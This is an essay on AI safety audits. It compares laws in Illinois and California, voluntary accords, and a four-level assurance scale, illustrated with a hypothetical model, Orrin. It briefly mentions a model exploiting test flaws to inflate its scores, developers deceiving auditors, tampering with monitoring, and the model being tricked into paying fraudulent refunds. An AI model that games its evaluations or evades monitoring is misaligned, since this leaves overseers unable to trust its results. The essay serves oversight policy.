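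The audit also covers less than the word "safety" suggests. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Orrin could therefore pay out thousands of fraudulent refunds at Tarn without affecting Halden's audit.

The Act also does not name a level of assurance. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not define that phrase. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually refers to the standards for auditing accounts, which call for reasonable assurance. No comparable body of standards exists for AI. One auditor might spend three weeks reading documents and another six months interviewing staff, and both could write that Halden had substantially complied. A reader could tell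 the difference only from the description of methods, if Halden had not redacted it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. Most people who read either document will read only the summary. Halden will write it, and "substantially complied" could easily become "passed an independent safety audit".

California took a lighter approach with two laws it enacted on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, and the Act does not specify what these auditors should conclude or how much assurance they should give.

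SB 813 includes two protections against reading too much into AI evaluations. The agency must state prominently on its website that its criteria are not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's check of that system against a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

An earlier version of the bill would have done the opposite. According to LegiPlex, certification could have given developers a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. A court would then have started by assuming that a certified developer had been careful, however little the certifier had examined, so dropping the presumption improved the bill.

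The statement on the agency's website offers weaker protection. Halden could still advertise that a "California-designated organisation" had audited Orrin, and Tarn's IT manager is much more likely to see the advertisement than the website.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out the audits the law covers without registering. Auditors must meet standards of independence, and the state can remove those who break the rules. Each report must include a signed statement that the auditor followed the Act, which could be true even if the audited model is dangerous.

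Auditors will also have to show their registration number on advertisements. Buyers can use it to look up the auditor, but they could also take it for a sign of official approval, much as patients took the CE mark on PIP's implants. According to the California Legislature's analysis of a 2025 draft, auditors would also have had to state the scope of the audit, which would help buyers more than a registration number.

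The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions. These evaluators contribute test results to the developer's own risk assessment and do not issue an audit-style opinion at a stated level of assurance.

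In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes internal controls and an external auditor. The Associated Press described it as a pledge by the companies to police themselves. Because no law backs the accord, the companies and their auditors have wide freedom to decide what an audit will conclude and how much work will support it.

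Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Evaluators who work inside a company can notice changes that a test before release would miss. They may also grow close to the people whose work they judge, a problem that auditors' independence rules have long tried to control. The companies have promised access, but access does not determine how confident the evaluators will be in their conclusions.

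### Four levels of assurance

A law that specified an assurance level would need a scale to refer to. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are their estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors rely on | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of several versions of the model, a few internal documents, and the company's own statements | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, practice that differs from the documents, and any deliberate concealment |
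| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internal calculations, samples of records, interviews across the company, and repeats of some company tests | Problems in areas they did not sample, undisclosed models, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to the models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
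| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, and tamper-evident records built into the computing hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The names do not match those that accountants use. Pell & Croft must look for material fraud as well as error, but auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are unlikely to detect fraud. At AAL-1 they take most of what the company tells them at face value, and at AAL-2 they gather more of their own evidence but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Auditors expect to catch most concealment only at AAL-3. A reader who knows financial audits could easily assume that "moderate assurance" from an AI auditor includes a duty to look for fraud, which it does not.

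Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. They designed AAL-4 partly for international agreements, in which the United States and China might need to verify what each other's companies were doing.

METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report shows what AAL-1 looks like in practice. METR (2025) had more access than most evaluators get, including redacted and unredacted drafts of the report and other unpublished material. It asked Anthropic for assurances about the models, then followed up in writing and in interviews with employees.

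Several features of the review still fit the lowest level. It was a one-time review of two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, although Anthropic argued that the conclusion would also hold for some later ones. METR relied on Anthropic's statements about matters that outsiders could not check, such as continuity with earlier models. It did not monitor the company continuously or have authority to inspect whatever it chose. METR might not have noticed if Anthropic's staff had tried to deceive it.

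Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if serious investment began soon. They acknowledge that standards in some other fields would not count AAL-1 work as an audit. They still call it an audit, which is a questionable choice given that they want to prevent over-reading, because that word influences the public more than the assurance level does.

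### Would grades, scope statements and expiry dates work?

Numbered grades would help readers who mistake limited assurance for the stronger kind, because they can see that 3 is higher than 1 without interpreting an adjective. But people also associate the number one with first place, so a customer who sees only "AAL-1 audited" on Halden's website could take it for the top grade.

A badge reading "level 1 of 4" would be clearer, because it includes a brief version of the contrasting statements that helped readers tell assurance reports apart. Adding that auditors at this level do not look for deception would make it better still. Halden could still boast that no AI auditor currently offers level 3 or 4, which might be true and would make level 2 sound like the best anyone could want.

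Scope statements would give careful readers more information. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the claim tested, what the tasks involved, the exact system, the time and computing budget, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how they checked that the result was valid. It illustrates the last point with METR's test of GPT-5.4. At first the model seemed able to complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The figure fell to about six hours when METR discounted successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

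Tarn's IT manager could check such a list for Orrin's version number and any mention of refunds, as he did with Marlow Cloud's SOC 2 report. Most of Tarn's customers would never open the document, and the evidence on auditors' reports gives little reason to think that a long explanation would correct their misunderstanding if they did.

Evaluators can avoid this by putting the scope into the sentence that people will quote. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-1 does this well by giving the three weeks of testing and the type of access before reporting that the auditors found no evidence of a dangerous ability. A journalist can still cut the first half, but only deliberately. Warnings about a specific company also seem to affect readers more than general disclaimers. "We did not test whether Orrin can be tricked into paying refunds" would probably help Tarn more than a page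 on the limits of AI evaluation.

An expiry date can work even for people who read nothing, if Halden has to take the badge down when the audit lapses. Brundage and colleagues propose that conclusions should lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true, for example because the developer has changed the model or its filters. METR does something similar manually. It tied its March and May reviews to particular versions of Anthropic's reports and promised a new review if later changes materially affected its opinions.

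Someone has to decide which changes to an AI model require a new audit. Accountants can judge whether an error matters by comparing it with the company's profit, but there is no agreed measure of how much a model must change before an old test stops applying. If every small update required a new audit, developers would either stop updating or stop being audited. But if only a new model name required one, Halden could loosen Orrin's filters and still keep its audit badge.

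Expiry would also be expensive. Suppose Halden changes Orrin materially every six weeks and an AAL-1 audit takes three. Each audit would finish only three weeks before the next change, so Orrin would lack a badge half the time. Auditing all nine or so versions in a year would cost $2.7 million to $5.4 million at the estimated prices, about as much as a year of AAL-3. Continuous automated monitoring makes more sense for systems that change this fast.

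Matters that change slowly, such as who in the company can stop a release, suit a yearly or half-yearly check. The annual audit in Illinois therefore makes sense for what that law covers, but it would be a poor basis for any claim about how Orrin behaves in November.

Legal liability for misquoting an evaluator also does not depend on readers being careful, because it applies to the writer. The Illinois Act already bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. If Halden wrote that its auditor had found no risk of catastrophe when the auditor had only checked compliance, the ban could well apply.

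The ban would not catch the most likely distortions. The claim "independently audited" is true, and a developer has a defence if it made a statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban also covers only developers. A similar rule might have deterred Binance's chief executive from calling the Mazars report an audit, but not the journalists who repeated the claim. Likewise, the ban would not stop Tarn from telling its customers that its refund assistant is "certified safe".

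Evaluators are in the best position to correct such claims quickly, if they are free to speak. Under contracts like OpenAI's, an evaluator might need a company's permission to explain why that company's launch announcement was misleading. A clause allowing evaluators to correct misquotations without permission would burden developers very little and give them a reason to quote accurately. METR has already obtained one improvement of this kind, since the companies in its pilot study of internal AI use had no right to approve its report on the industry.

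### The risk of demanding too much

A serious argument against making partial checks harder to sell is that developers could stop giving evaluators access. Outside Illinois, most developers that give it do so by choice. If governments or large customers accepted nothing below AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues consider very difficult at best today, no auditor could satisfy them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for AAL-1 or AAL-2, and evaluators would see less of what happens inside the companies.

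That would be a loss, because modest checks can find problems without full access or several years of work. METR's follow-up questions during its review of the 2025 sabotage report helped Anthropic notice an internal misunderstanding about how its training methods might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. In May 2026, METR caught the miscounted survey answer and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report in response.

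Auditors also need standards to audit against. At the hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and warned that a register without them "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents businesses that would rather not have the rule, but its point about standards is sound. Without settled methods, an auditor under pressure to give high assurance may give readers a confident opinion based on weak work. By doing partial checks now, evaluators also learn which methods should become standards.

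This is a reason not to demand high assurance before anyone can provide it, but it does not justify vague labels. Halden could keep buying the same three-week evaluation and describe it as "level 1 of 4, for the June version, not including refunds". A customer put off by that description was probably relying on something the evaluators never checked. Some developers might still withdraw if honest labels made evaluations less useful in advertising, and regulators would have to weigh that loss.

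The opposite danger is that partial checks become permanent. If customers find all outside evaluations equally reassuring, Halden has no commercial reason to spend $1 million on AAL-2 when AAL-1 costs a third as much. Companies buying assurance on their emissions face the same incentive.

Matching the assurance level to the use would give developers a reason to seek higher levels while leaving room for cheaper checks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments write audits into their purchasing rules, with stronger requirements for uses such as health and defence. A hospital or defence ministry could require AAL-2 for a frontier model. Tarn, which does not need a grade for the whole of Halden, could ask Halden or an outside tester to spend a few days trying to trick Orrin into paying refunds on orders nobody placed, with Orrin given the tools and spending limits it will have in Tarn's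 shop.
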